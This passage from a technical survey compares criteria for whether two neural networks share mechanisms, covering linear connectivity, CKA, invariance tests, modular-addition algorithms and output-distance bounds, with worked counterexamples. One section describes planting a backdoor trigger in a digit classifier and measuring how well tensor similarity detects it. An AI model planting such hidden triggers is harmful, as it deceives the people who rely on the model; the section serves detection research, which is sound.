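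Testing one variable at a time can miss differences in the features that two networks use. Lubana and colleagues argue that such tests are enough, because a network that is invariant to two interventions separately must also be invariant to both together. Their proof requires the network to be invariant on inputs that the other intervention has already altered, which tests on the original data do not establish. Suppose that six features each indicate the correct label in every image. One network takes a majority vote of the first three features, and another takes a majority vote of the last three. Randomizing any single feature leaves both networks' answers correct, so both are invariant to all six interventions and count as mechanistically similar, although they share no features. Randomizing the first two features together would change some of the first network's answers and none of the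 second's. The example violates the assumption that the variables are independent, but so does any feature that is useful only because it tends to occur with the correct label.

### Networks that rely on a planted cue

Lubana and colleagues added a box of 3 × 3 pixels to the photographs of CIFAR-10 so that they could change one feature and nothing else. The position of the box depended on the correct label, so it was a spurious feature, one that indicates the label but is unrelated to the object. Networks trained on images where the box reliably indicated the label came to depend on it.

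In one experiment, 60% of the training images had the box. Lubana and colleagues then trained the network further on 2,500 images without it, using several methods. Ordinary fine-tuning only lowers the loss on the new images. Their method, connectivity-based fine-tuning, also raises the loss on the straight line back to the original network and pulls together the average activations for images with and without the box. The table gives the accuracy of an 18-layer network after each method.

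| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning | Connectivity-based fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in its usual position | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Photograph replaced, box kept | 83.4% | 8.8% |

On images without a box, the two networks are within two percentage points of each other. With the box in a random position, they are about 50 points apart, because the first network still follows the box and the second mostly ignores it. Fine-tuning on clean images therefore left the old mechanism in place, even though following the box did not help on those images.

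The same results show a weakness of a yes-or-no definition. When 90% of the original images had the box, ordinary fine-tuning produced a network with 49.6% accuracy on randomly placed boxes, about twice the 23.6% in the table. Neither network is invariant to the box or to the photograph, so they count as similar under the definition even though they differ greatly in how much they depend on each. A recovery criterion could instead measure how much each intervention raises each network's loss and set a tolerance on the difference.

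### Does a barrier mean a different mechanism?

Lubana and colleagues claim in their abstract to demonstrate that two networks use dissimilar mechanisms if they are not linearly connected, but in the body of the paper they present this as a conjecture. If the conjecture is true, a barrier between a perturbed run and its reference run would be enough to show that the mechanism had changed.

The conjecture needs an exception for reordered neurons, because reordering can create a barrier without changing the network's function or invariances. Lubana and colleagues therefore apply the claim only to networks that remain unconnected after permutation alignment. They align the networks using the activation matching of Ainsworth and colleagues and, like Entezari and colleagues, do not consider rescaling.

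Their experiments fit the conjecture. Networks trained with and without the box had barriers on the straight line between them, even after alignment, although simple curved paths connected them. They also fine-tuned networks for 100 epochs on images without the box. At a high learning rate (step size), a barrier appeared between the networks before and after fine-tuning, and the later network no longer depended on the box. At lower rates, the two usually remained linearly connected and responded similarly to the altered images. When the box had predicted the label perfectly in the original training, a barrier appeared even at a low rate, probably because the network had learned nothing about the photographs that it could reuse.

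The mathematical support for the conjecture is limited. For a simplified network with one hidden layer, Lubana and colleagues prove the converse, that two networks cannot be linearly connected if they rely on features of different complexity. This leaves open whether a barrier can also separate networks that use the same mechanism.

A counterexample to the conjecture would be a pair of networks with the same invariances and a barrier that no reordering removes. Standard-width ResNet-20 networks from independent seeds are candidates, since weight matching failed to connect them. Even if they have the same invariances, the conjecture could still hold, because the search may have missed a better reordering. A barrier that remains after alignment is therefore a reason to test for a change of mechanism but does not establish one.

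The connectivity-based method gives mixed evidence on how closely barriers and mechanisms are related. Removing the part of the method that raises a barrier reduced accuracy on images with randomly placed boxes only from 73.4% to 69.3% on CIFAR-10, but from 36.4% to 17.5% on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes.

### Language models that read sentences differently

Mechanisms can also differ between runs without anyone planting a feature. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) compared copies of BERT fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the seed, which set the order of the examples and the initial weights of the final layer.

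One shortcut for this task is answering "follows" whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first. It works on many ordinary examples but fails on pairs such as "The doctor phoned the lawyer" and "The lawyer phoned the doctor". A diagnostic set called HANS contains pairs that such shortcuts get wrong. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) had already reported that copies with similar scores on ordinary examples ranged from 5% to 55% accuracy on the word-overlap pairs in HANS. Guessing would give 50%, so even the best copies were unreliable on these pairs.

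Juneja and colleagues used these models to test whether connectivity is related to use of the shortcut. They grouped the models by the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any stretch of the line between two models. Models in the larger of the two resulting groups were sensitive to sentence structure, though they had other shortcuts, while those in the smaller group treated a sentence more like an unordered set of words. Models within a group were well connected, but the loss rose on the lines between groups. The loss was computed on ordinary examples, yet it helped to predict how the models behaved on unfamiliar ones. Models that detect duplicate questions also fell into two groups, which differed in their sensitivity to word order.

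The difference often became more fixed with further training. Duplicate-question models near the boundary sometimes drifted towards the larger group, but those near the centre of either group moved closer to that centre. If a perturbation pushed a run well into the other group, longer training might therefore never bring it back.

Reordered neurons probably do not explain the groups. Juneja and colleagues tried to align the neurons within each attention head and found that the existing order was already the best match, as one might expect of models with the same pretrained weights. They acknowledge that they may have missed a better reordering. The two groups also differed in accuracy on ordinary examples, which is a more serious complication because the barriers may partly reflect how well the models had learned the task. The ordinary distance between weights gave similar groups, which suggests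 that the barrier was not the only useful measurement.

Juneja and colleagues, like Lubana and colleagues, infer the mechanism from behaviour. A diagnostic set is a set of inputs with answers, so their tests are close to comparing predictions on better-chosen inputs. Experimenters can use their knowledge of likely shortcuts to choose these inputs, but they can still miss a mechanism that nobody has thought of.

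### Two algorithms for modular addition

Small arithmetic tasks let researchers look for the algorithm itself. In modular addition, sums wrap around as hours do on a clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59 and found two algorithms that both start by placing the numbers on a circle. Number a gets the position

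(cos(wa), sin(wa)), with w = 2πk/59

where the whole number k, the frequency, sets how far apart neighbouring numbers lie.

The Clock algorithm adds the angles of the two inputs. It does so by multiplying their coordinates, since cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb). Each candidate answer c then gets the score

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

The Pizza algorithm averages the two positions instead. The average of two points on a circle lies in the direction halfway between them, or in the opposite direction, and its distance from the centre is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. From this point the network can recover the direction of the sum, and the scores become

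Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The first algorithm needs multiplication, which attention can provide. The second needs absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The Clock and Pizza scores are both highest at the right answer, but the Pizza score also depends on the difference between the inputs. On a 12-hour dial with k = 1, the right answer to 8 + 6 scores 1 under Clock and 0.87 under Pizza. For 1 + 7, the inputs are on opposite sides of the dial, so their average is at the centre. Pizza then scores every answer zero, while Clock still scores the right answer 1. Real networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies.

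Zhong and colleagues turned these differences into two measurements:

- Gradient symmetricity is the cosine similarity between the slopes of a score with respect to the two inputs' positions. It was 99% in their example of a Pizza network and 33% in their Clock network.
- Distance irrelevance is the spread in the right answer's score among pairs of inputs with the same difference, divided by its spread over all pairs. It was 0.17 in the Pizza network and 0.85 in the Clock network.

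As a further check, they kept only one circle of the Pizza network and compared its scores with those predicted by each formula. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation and the Clock formula about 75%. This comparison is stronger evidence about the algorithm than accuracy is, because it tests the scores of all 59 candidate answers for every pair of inputs.

Addition modulo 59 has only 3,481 possible input pairs, so two networks could agree on all of them and still use different algorithms. No new inputs remain on which they could differ, but the algorithm still affects how a network behaves when damaged. With only one circle left, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the inputs, whereas the Clock network's did not depend on the difference.

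The two example networks had different architectures, because the Pizza network's attention was fixed. A perturbed run has the same architecture as its reference run, so this comparison alone would be a poor guide to recovery. But Zhong and colleagues also report that small changes to the training settings or initialization can lead to a different algorithm, and that some networks run several imperfect copies of Pizza in parallel.

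### One network, several descriptions

Whether different seeds lead to the same circuit, meaning the group of neurons and weights that carries out an algorithm, can depend on how abstractly the circuits are described. For modular addition, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks carry out the same abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. Under the exact theorem, the remainders after division by 3 and by 4 identify any number below 12. For example, only 11 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 4. A modulus of 59 is prime, so it can't be split into smaller factors this way. But a neuron with frequency 15 responds strongly to numbers about 59/15, or 3.93, apart, so if it responds strongly to one number, it also does so to the numbers four above and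 four below. Several groups of such neurons with different frequencies together identify one answer.

Two Clock networks can also differ at a finer level, in the frequencies they use. The task favours no frequency, because 59 is prime and multiplying every number by the same nonzero factor modulo 59 keeps all the sums correct while turning one frequency into another. Whether two networks have the same mechanism therefore depends on the level of comparison. A Clock and a Pizza have the same mechanism if both are described as approximate remainder algorithms, and two Clocks with different frequencies do if frequencies are ignored.

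One objection to the whole criterion is that, if a network has several correct mechanistic descriptions, there may be no fact about whether a perturbed run recovered its mechanism until someone chooses a description.

One reply is that every recovery criterion requires choosing what to measure, and an experimenter can make this choice before perturbing the run, as Lubana and colleagues do with their list of interventions. The choice is also less arbitrary than the objection suggests, because some descriptions predict more than others. Distinguishing Clock from Pizza lets an experimenter predict which sums each will get wrong after damage, a difference that a description covering both cannot predict.

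Independent seeds give another reason to describe the mechanism in detail. If all seeds learn the approximate remainder algorithm, finding it in a perturbed run shows only that training worked. Finding the same frequencies as in the reference run would be better evidence that the perturbed run had kept or regained something specific to that run. These replies make the criterion usable, but two experimenters who choose different levels of detail can still correctly reach opposite verdicts about the same run.

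### Comparing whole functions from the weights

In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) compare the functions that two networks compute over all inputs, which avoids having to choose a description. They want a measure that does not depend on a data set, ignores symmetries of the weights and is practical for large networks. They know of no such measure for ordinary networks, so they use networks in which each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs instead of applying a function such as ReLU. The output of such a network is a polynomial in its inputs, with coefficients determined by the weights.

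Their measure, tensor similarity, equals the cosine similarity of two functions f and g over random inputs x from a standard Gaussian distribution:

similarity = E[f(x)·g(x)] / √(E[‖f(x)‖²] · E[‖g(x)‖²])

Here E is the average over all such inputs. Calculating layer by layer from the weights gives an exact value without sampling. The result is 1 only if one function is a positive multiple of the other.

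Tensor similarity can detect a difference that a test on the training images would miss. In the example of the black corner pixel, let x₁ be an ordinary pixel and x₂ the corner pixel, and take f = x₁² and g = x₁² + x₁x₂. The two functions agree on every training image because x₂ is always zero there. Their tensor similarity is 3/√(3 × 4), or about 0.87, and a value below 1 shows that they differ without a test on images with a brighter corner.

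Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested this advantage with a backdoor, a hidden rule that a special input triggers. They trained a network to read house numbers, then continued training with a small black diamond on 10% of the images and the label "9" for all of those. The trigger came to work 96% of the time, while test accuracy on clean images was 81%. To measure how visible the change was, they subtracted the average similarity between checkpoints (saved states of the network) from before and after the backdoor from the average similarity within each period:

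| Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Weights, by cosine similarity | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, score for "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity detected the backdoor better than any other comparison that did not require knowing the trigger. Testing the outputs directly would have worked better for someone who knew the trigger.

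Another of their experiments resembles a recovery test. They trained a network on all ten digits, removed the 9s from the training data, and then put them back. The part of the function that scores "9" changed when the 9s were removed and became similar to its earlier form after they returned. By this measure, the network recovered from the change in its training data, at least for the digit 9.

Despite its use in research on mechanisms, tensor similarity compares functions and not algorithms. One neuron can compute x·y directly. Two neurons can compute the same product as

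x·y = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

The similarity is exactly 1, although the first network multiplies two inputs and the second subtracts one square from another. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues intend this because they want the score to ignore how a network spreads a computation over its neurons, but it is a limitation for anyone who wants to distinguish Clock from Pizza.

The measure also depends on the choice of inputs. It averages over Gaussian inputs, which are mostly images of random noise, so a difference on realistic photographs may contribute little to the result. It does not apply to most current networks, because their activation functions are not polynomials.

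### Comparing responses to further training

All these tests compare two networks at one moment. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) instead proposes counting two checkpoints as alike if they respond alike when someone perturbs training and lets it continue. This test can distinguish checkpoints that compute the same function. It can even distinguish checkpoints with identical weights, because many optimizers store information about earlier gradients that affects later steps.

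Truong trained small transformers on addition modulo 97, using ten random initializations and two settings of weight decay for each. From the resulting 20 runs he took 114 checkpoints, all from before the network first reached 95% test accuracy. The perturbation was a pulse in which weight decay was three times its normal strength for 200 steps. He trained a second copy of each checkpoint on the same batches without the pulse and measured the response as

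D = log₁₀(test loss with the pulse) − log₁₀(test loss without it)

He repeated this three times per checkpoint with different later batches. A response is useful for comparing checkpoints only if it varies more between them than between repetitions. At 500 steps after the checkpoint, the variance between checkpoints was 0.1334 and the variance between repetitions was 0.0095, which gives

reproducibility = 0.1334 / (0.1334 + 0.0095) = 0.934

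The response therefore depended mostly on the checkpoint rather than on the batches that followed. The figure was 0.59 at 1,000 steps and 0.53 at 2,000 steps, because the effect of the later batches had grown much faster than the differences between checkpoints.

Measuring a response takes extra training, so it would help to predict the response from the checkpoint alone. Truong computed fifteen descriptors of each checkpoint's weights, activations and gradients. Within a run, these descriptors explained about 10% to 18% of the variation in the response that was left after he accounted for the losses and the size of the weights.

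The descriptors failed across runs. For each checkpoint, Truong looked for a partner from a different initialization that would respond in the same way. Adding the descriptors to the ordinary measurements reduced the average difference in response between partners by 16.1%. He then made placebo descriptors by keeping the part of each descriptor that the ordinary measurements could predict and shuffling the rest between runs. The placebos gave a median improvement of 12.9%, and 30% of them did at least as well as the real descriptors. Most of the apparent benefit therefore required no information about the particular checkpoint beyond its losses and the size of its weights.

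Truong added an artificial signal to check that his test could detect a real one. The test detected the artificial signal reliably only when it was about 7.7 times as strong as the signal he measured in the descriptors. He concludes that a lack of sensitivity is unlikely to explain the failure, but this holds only for strong signals. The test could easily have missed a real signal as weak as the one he measured.

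This small study covers one task, one architecture and one kind of perturbation, and Truong developed the descriptor analysis partly on the data he used to evaluate it. The reproducibility result is more secure because it comes from fresh runs with a procedure he had fixed beforehand. To use the idea as a recovery criterion, an experimenter would give the same pulse to the perturbed run and its reference run and compare their responses. A match would show only that the two runs respond alike to that pulse over that number of steps, and they might still respond differently to noise in their weights.

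## Which criteria imply which

Passing one test sometimes guarantees passing another. For two networks with the same architecture, the following chain holds, where each arrow means "implies":

identical weights → identical functions → identical predictions → identical accuracy

Identical weights imply identical outputs for every input, which in turn imply identical predictions and equal loss. Identical predictions imply equal accuracy but not equal loss. For example, if one network gives the correct answer "cat" a probability of 0.51 and another gives it 0.99, both predict "cat", but their losses on that image are 0.67 and 0.01.

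None of these implications holds in reverse. Swapping two neurons changes a network's weights but not its function. Two networks can both answer "cat" without computing the same function, and two classifiers can make the same number of errors on different images.

If we replace exact equality with a tolerance, only the implication from similar predictions to similar accuracy remains reliable. Two networks that disagree on 1% of inputs differ in accuracy by at most one percentage point. Nearly equal weights don't guarantee similar predictions, because a rescaled neuron can magnify a small change in the weights.

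Two networks that compute the same function have the same loss on every altered input, so they share mechanisms if a mechanism is defined as a set of invariances. They can still use different algorithms, so they need not share mechanisms if a mechanism is defined as an algorithm. For example, one network can multiply two numbers directly while another gets the same product by subtracting one square from another.

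CKA and linear connectivity do not fit into the chain of implications. Two networks with identical weights have a CKA of 1 and a barrier of zero. Networks that compute the same function can still have a lower CKA or a nonzero barrier, and neither a CKA of 1 nor a zero barrier guarantees identical predictions. Three small networks are enough to provide counterexamples.

### Swapped neurons

Take two ReLU neurons whose outgoing weights are both 1:

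f(x) = ReLU(w₁x) + ReLU(w₂x)

With incoming weights (1, −1), one neuron handles positive inputs and the other negative inputs, so the network computes |x|. With (−1, 1), the neurons have exchanged roles and the network still computes |x|. Suppose that the data are x = −2, −1, 1 and 2, with |x| as the target. The average squared error is zero for both networks. Halfway between them, both incoming weights are zero and so is every output, which gives an error of

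(4 + 1 + 1 + 4) / 4 = 2.5

The barrier is 2.5, although the two networks compute the same function. CKA is 1 because their activations are the same apart from their order. Swapping the neurons of one network makes the weights equal and removes the barrier.

A CKA of 1 between hidden layers does not guarantee equal predictions, because two networks with the same hidden layer can have different outgoing weights. For example, a network with two ReLU hidden units and incoming weights (1, −1) computes |x| if its outgoing weights are (1, 1), but x if they are (1, −1).

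The swapped pair contradicts the claim in the abstract by Lubana and colleagues that a barrier implies different mechanisms. It does not contradict the conjecture in the body of their paper, which allows for architectural symmetries. An appendix restates the conjecture with an exception only for reordered neurons, which makes it too strong. For example, a single neuron with incoming and outgoing weights of 1 and 1 computes the same function as one with weights of 10 and 0.1. Halfway between them, the weights are 5.5 and 0.55, which about triples the output. This creates a barrier that the exception doesn't cover, because a single neuron cannot be reordered.

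Reordered solutions are more likely in practice than rescaled ones. Lubana and colleagues point out that reordering a network's neurons before training and then running the same recipe produces the original solution in the new order. The original and reordered starting points are equally likely under random initialization.

An early enough perturbation can also swap the neurons. Suppose that training adjusts only the incoming weights and that the reference run starts at (0.1, −0.1) and ends at (1, −1). Pushing the first weight by −0.2 and the second by +0.2 at the start gives (−0.1, 0.1), and gradient descent then goes to (−1, 1). At the end of training, the push would have to move each weight by more than 1 to have the same effect. If the early push changes only the first weight, both neurons respond only to negative inputs. The network then outputs zero for every positive input and its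 error stays at 1.25, so the run does not even recover its loss.

A lemma behind Lubana and colleagues' theorem about features of different complexity explains the barrier between the swapped networks. It applies to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and equal positive outgoing weights. If the loss is zero all along the line between two such networks, each neuron is active on the same training examples at both ends. This is because a ReLU neuron's output bends upwards along the line wherever the neuron switches on or off, so the sum of the outputs cannot stay constant if any neuron switches. (The lemma as stated does not account for a borderline case, in which a neuron's summed input falls to exactly zero at one end.) In the swapped pair, positive inputs activate a different neuron at each end, so there must be a barrier. When the same neurons are active at both ends, the output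 changes linearly along the line, as it would in a linear model.

### How many weights share a function

For some networks, researchers know exactly which weights give the same function. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) gives conditions under which a ReLU network's function determines its weights up to reordering and positive rescaling. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* points out that rescaling does not preserve the function for tanh, an S-shaped activation function that levels off at −1 and 1. Reversing the sign of every weight attached to a tanh neuron does preserve it, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

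Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, studied tanh networks with one hidden layer. Sussmann proved in 1992 that if such a network has no redundant neurons, the only other weights that give the same function come from reordering neurons and reversing signs. With two neurons, this gives eight sets of weights, including the original, each separate from the others.

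A network has redundant neurons if a smaller one could compute the same function. This happens when a neuron has an incoming or outgoing weight of zero, or when two neurons have the same incoming weight and bias, up to a common sign. Farrugia-Roberts gives an algorithm that removes or merges redundant neurons, makes the remaining incoming weights positive and sorts the neurons into a standard order. For these networks, two compute the same function exactly when the algorithm gives the same result for both, so comparing the results tests whether the functions are identical without using any data.

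Even one redundant neuron connects the otherwise separate solutions. Farrugia-Roberts proves that a path of straight segments then joins any two equivalent sets of weights, and that the function stays the same along the whole path. If at least half the neurons are redundant, seven segments are enough.

The main step of the proof also works for the swapped ReLU neurons if we add a third neuron with all its weights at zero. This spare neuron copies the incoming weight of one of the others, whose outgoing weight then shifts gradually to the spare. The old neuron can then serve as the spare for the next transfer. After three transfers the original neurons have swapped places, and the network has computed |x| throughout. The barrier on the straight line between the two solutions is still 2.5, so a barrier on the straight line does not show that a region of higher loss separates two solutions.

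### Linearly connected solutions that disagree

For the opposite case, take a linear model with two inputs:

f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose that x₁ and x₂ both equal the target y in every training example, much as shape and background might both indicate a cow. Any linear model whose weights add up to 1 then fits the data perfectly. The solutions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are linearly connected, because the weights on the line between them, (1 − α, α), also add up to 1. They agree on every training example, but on the input (1, 0) the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. They also have different invariances, since randomizing x₂ changes only the second solution's output.

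Lubana and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that any two solutions of a linear system can be interpolated, whatever their mechanisms. They conjecture only that a barrier between two solutions implies different mechanisms, which leaves open that solutions with different mechanisms can be joined by a line without a barrier.

Computing the barrier on the revealing input would not distinguish the two solutions. If the correct answer for (1, 0) is 1, the squared error along the line is α², which never rises above α, the linear interpolation between the losses at the two ends. The difference appears only in those end losses, which are 0 and 1. Lubana and colleagues also define a stricter test, mechanistic connectivity, which requires low loss at both ends and no barrier between them on every altered data set. This pair fails that test because the loss at one end is 1.

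Gradient descent can produce such a pair from one perturbation. The slope of the loss is the same for both weights, so training changes them by equal amounts and leaves the difference w₁ − w₂ unchanged. A reference run that starts at (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5). Adding 0.5 to w₁ and subtracting 0.5 from w₂ at any step makes the run end at (1, 0). The training loss does not change, and more training would not undo the perturbation. If the perturbation adds 0.5 to both weights, training corrects it completely.

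### An unused neuron

The last network has two inputs and two hidden neurons without activation functions. The neurons output x₁ and c·x₂, and the outgoing weights are 1 and 0. The network therefore computes x₁ whatever the value of c.

Compare a network with c = 0 to one with a different value of c, using the four inputs (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The activations already average zero. The overlap between the two networks comes only from the first neuron and contributes 4² = 16 to the numerator of CKA. The two terms in the denominator are 4 and 4√(1 + c⁴), so

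CKA = 16 / (4 × 4√(1 + c⁴)) = 1 / √(1 + c⁴)

| c | CKA with the c = 0 network |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.996 |
| 1 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.01 |

The barrier is zero because moving along the straight line between the networks changes only c. These networks are the same by every criterion based on behaviour or connectivity, yet their CKA can be as low as we like. CKA detects a real difference, since the hidden activations contain x₂ in one network but not in the other.

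Training on these four inputs without weight decay would not remove the difference. The second neuron's outgoing weight is zero, so the gradient of the loss with respect to its incoming weights is also zero. The outgoing weight stays at zero because x₂ is uncorrelated with the target. Weight decay would gradually shrink c.

### Nearly equal outputs

In larger networks, identical outputs do constrain the last hidden layer. The result applies to classifiers and language models that compute the score of each answer y as

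score(x, y) = f(x)·g(y)

where f(x) is the list of activations in the last hidden layer, g(y) is the list of outgoing weights for answer y, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding them up. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Suppose that two such models give the same probabilities for every input, and that the activations and the differences between the answers' weights each spread over all available dimensions. The last condition is called diversity. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, restate a known theorem that the activations of the two models must then be related by an invertible linear change:

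f(x) = A·f′(x)

An analogous conclusion does not apply to networks with an unused neuron, because their outgoing weights are zero along one dimension. Even when the diversity condition holds, CKA can be below 1, because some invertible linear changes affect it. If the linear map A stretches one of two equally varying, uncorrelated directions threefold, CKA falls to 0.78.

Two separate runs almost never give exactly the same probabilities, so the more practical case is when they are nearly equal. Nielsen and colleagues prove that a small KL divergence does not guarantee similar activations. In their construction, the activations for each class form a cluster that points in the same direction as that class's outgoing weights. A second model has the same clusters in a different order around the origin, so each class has different neighbours. Lengthening the outgoing weights makes both models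 almost certain of the right answer, which shrinks the KL divergence between them without changing the activations.

| Length of outgoing weights | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The mean canonical correlation, a CCA score, is 1 when one set of activations is a linear transformation of the other. Two models can both have a loss close to zero and still have unrelated representations.

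In a related case from real training, Nielsen and colleagues trained 18-layer classifiers on CIFAR-10 with only two neurons in the last hidden layer. In one run, the cluster for trucks lay between those for cars and ships, and in another it lay between those for cars and horses. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, and the mean canonical correlation was 0.55. The KL divergence between the two models was about 1.1, so they show that representations can differ when losses are nearly equal, but not that they can differ when outputs are nearly equal. Having only two neurons for ten classes probably makes such rearrangements more likely.

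Two models can have a small KL divergence and still differ in their representations, because KL divergence gives almost no weight to improbable answers. Suppose one model gives the wrong answer "spaceship" a probability of 10⁻⁶, another gives it 10⁻⁹, and both give the rest to "cat". The KL divergence is only about 0.000006, but the natural logarithms of the two "spaceship" probabilities differ by 6.9. A distance that uses these logarithms constrains the representations more tightly, because the models' scores for the answers depend directly on the logarithms.

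Nielsen and colleagues proposed one such distance in 2025, based on how much the differences in log-probability vary. If this distance is at most ε and the last hidden layer has M neurons, their measure of representational dissimilarity is at most 2Mε. That measure never exceeds 1, so the bound is useful only when ε is below 1/(2M). For the CIFAR-10 models, this threshold was 0.25, but the distance between them was about 1.55. In experiments on synthetic data, wider networks had smaller distances between them and more similar representations.

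A simpler version appears in a follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*. Logits are the scores before softmax. After centring them so that they average zero for each input, the squared logit distance d² is the average, over inputs, of the summed squared differences between the two models' logits. For models with m neurons in the last hidden layer,

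mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d² / (m·μ)

where μ is the variance of one model's logits along the weakest of the m directions in which they vary. A small logit distance therefore does guarantee similar representations, provided that no direction is too weak.

KL divergence can also give a guarantee, if neither model assigns any answer a probability below some τ. In that case,

d² ≤ (4·(log τ)² / τ) × KL divergence

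With τ = 0.001, a KL divergence of 0.0001 only guarantees that d² is below about 19. In a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 0.00002, and the limit on d² rises to about 2,300. The 2026 paper therefore describes the guarantee as too weak to be useful in practice.

The paper tests the difference by distillation, in which a student network learns to copy a teacher's outputs. On synthetic data, students trained with KL divergence and students trained on logits both matched the teacher's 99.9% accuracy, but their mean canonical correlation with the teacher was 0.58 for the KL students and 0.999 for the logit students. On images of birds, linear classifiers could hardly recover attributes such as crest colour from the KL students' activations but did much better with the logit students'. On both data sets, the logit students also ended closer to the teacher by KL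 divergence, so some of their advantage may come from more successful training.

These theorems cover only the last hidden layer, and they show that different representations are possible, not that they are common. A perturbed run shares its initialization and much of its history with its reference run, so it may keep a similar arrangement of clusters even though its outputs do not guarantee this.

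### What ties representations to the function

*Not all solutions are created equal* describes every solution of a two-layer linear network, which multiplies its input by a weight matrix W₁ and then by a second matrix W₂. The paper classifies the solutions by the quantity whose sum of squares they minimize. The table lists what each type leaves undetermined. An unseen input direction is one that is always zero in the training data, such as x₁ − x₂ when the two inputs are always equal.

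| Type of solution | Quantity minimized | Outputs in unseen directions fixed? | Similarities between hidden activations fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | none | no | no |
| Least-squares | the product W₂W₁ | yes | no |
| Minimum representation norm | hidden activations and W₂ | no | yes |
| Minimum weight norm | W₁ and W₂ | yes | yes |

A general or least-squares solution can have almost any hidden representation. The paper illustrates this with a network trained to place items in a hierarchy, whose hidden activations for those items form the outline of an elephant. For minimum-representation-norm and minimum-weight-norm solutions (the lower half of the table), the training data determine the similarity between every pair of inputs, so two solutions of the same type have a CKA of 1. Two solutions of different types can still have different representations when they compute the same function.

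The network with an unused neuron is a least-squares solution for every c. Its squared weights add up to 2 + c², so only c = 0 gives a minimum-weight-norm solution. In the linear model with two equal inputs, (0.5, 0.5) is the least-squares solution, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) merely fit the data.

Two kinds of noise have different effects on these choices. Noise on the inputs adds to the expected loss in proportion to the squared size of W₂W₁, so the solutions that cope best with it are exactly the least-squares ones. This favours (0.5, 0.5) over (1, 0) but does not affect c, because W₂W₁ is the same for every c. Noise on the weights favours minimum-representation-norm solutions. In the network with an unused neuron, noise of variance σ² on the two outgoing weights adds

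σ²(1 + c²)

to the expected squared error. This is ten times as much at c = 3 as at c = 0.

Good performance on new data does not imply that the task determines the representation either. The paper proves that solutions with almost arbitrary representations can achieve the lowest possible error on a second data set.

These proofs do not extend to networks with activation functions, but the paper's experiments with ReLU networks gave similar results. The networks had 1,024 hidden neurons and were trained to classify handwritten digits. One experiment reshaped a network's hidden activations into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted class of any training image. Others rescaled neurons, duplicated them or added neurons with outgoing weights of zero, all of which preserve a network's outputs. Noise on the weights increased the test error of these altered networks faster than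 that of the originals, though duplication did less harm because some of the noise averaged out. This difference did not appear when the noise was added to the inputs.

For a perturbed run, the meaning of a low CKA depends partly on the training recipe. If the recipe favours small weights or robustness to weight noise, two runs with the same function should have similar representations, so a low CKA is a reason to look for a difference in function. Without such a preference, a low CKA is much weaker evidence of a difference in function. Many recipes include weight decay, and the paper suggests that gradient descent may favour small-norm solutions even without it, but neither guarantees that a finished network has reached the minimum norm.

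### Implications and counterexamples

The implications below apply to networks that have the same architecture and have finished training. "Linearly connected" refers to the barrier between two networks on the training data, before any alignment.

| If two networks have … | must they also have …? | Answer | Reason or counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| identical weights | equal loss and predictions, a CKA of 1, no barrier and the same mechanism | yes | the finished networks are the same |
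| identical functions | identical weights | no | \|x\| with swapped neurons |
| identical functions | equal predictions, accuracy and loss | yes | all three depend only on the outputs |
| identical functions | the same invariances | yes | equal loss on every altered input |
| identical functions | the same algorithm | no | a product computed directly or from two squares |
| identical functions | a CKA of 1 | no | unused neuron: CKA of 0.11 at c = 3 |
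| identical functions | linear connectivity | no | \|x\| with swapped neurons: barrier of 2.5 |
| equal predictions | equal loss | no | "cat" with a probability of 0.51 or 0.99 |
| equal accuracy or loss | equal predictions | no | the same number of errors on different images |
| a small KL divergence | similar representations | no | clusters in a different order |
| a small logit distance | linearly related representations in the last hidden layer | approximately | the bound requires sufficient variance in every direction |
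| a CKA of 1 | equal predictions | no | x and \|x\| from the same hidden layer |
| a CKA of 1 | linear connectivity | no | \|x\| with swapped neurons |
| linear connectivity | a CKA of 1 | no | unused neuron |
| linear connectivity | equal predictions on new inputs | no | linear model trained on x₁ = x₂ |
| linear connectivity | the same invariances | no | linear model trained on x₁ = x₂ |
| the same invariances | linear connectivity | no | \|x\| with swapped neurons |
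| the same invariances | linear connectivity after allowing for all symmetries | unknown | the conjecture of Lubana and colleagues |

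## Experiments that score one perturbation by several criteria

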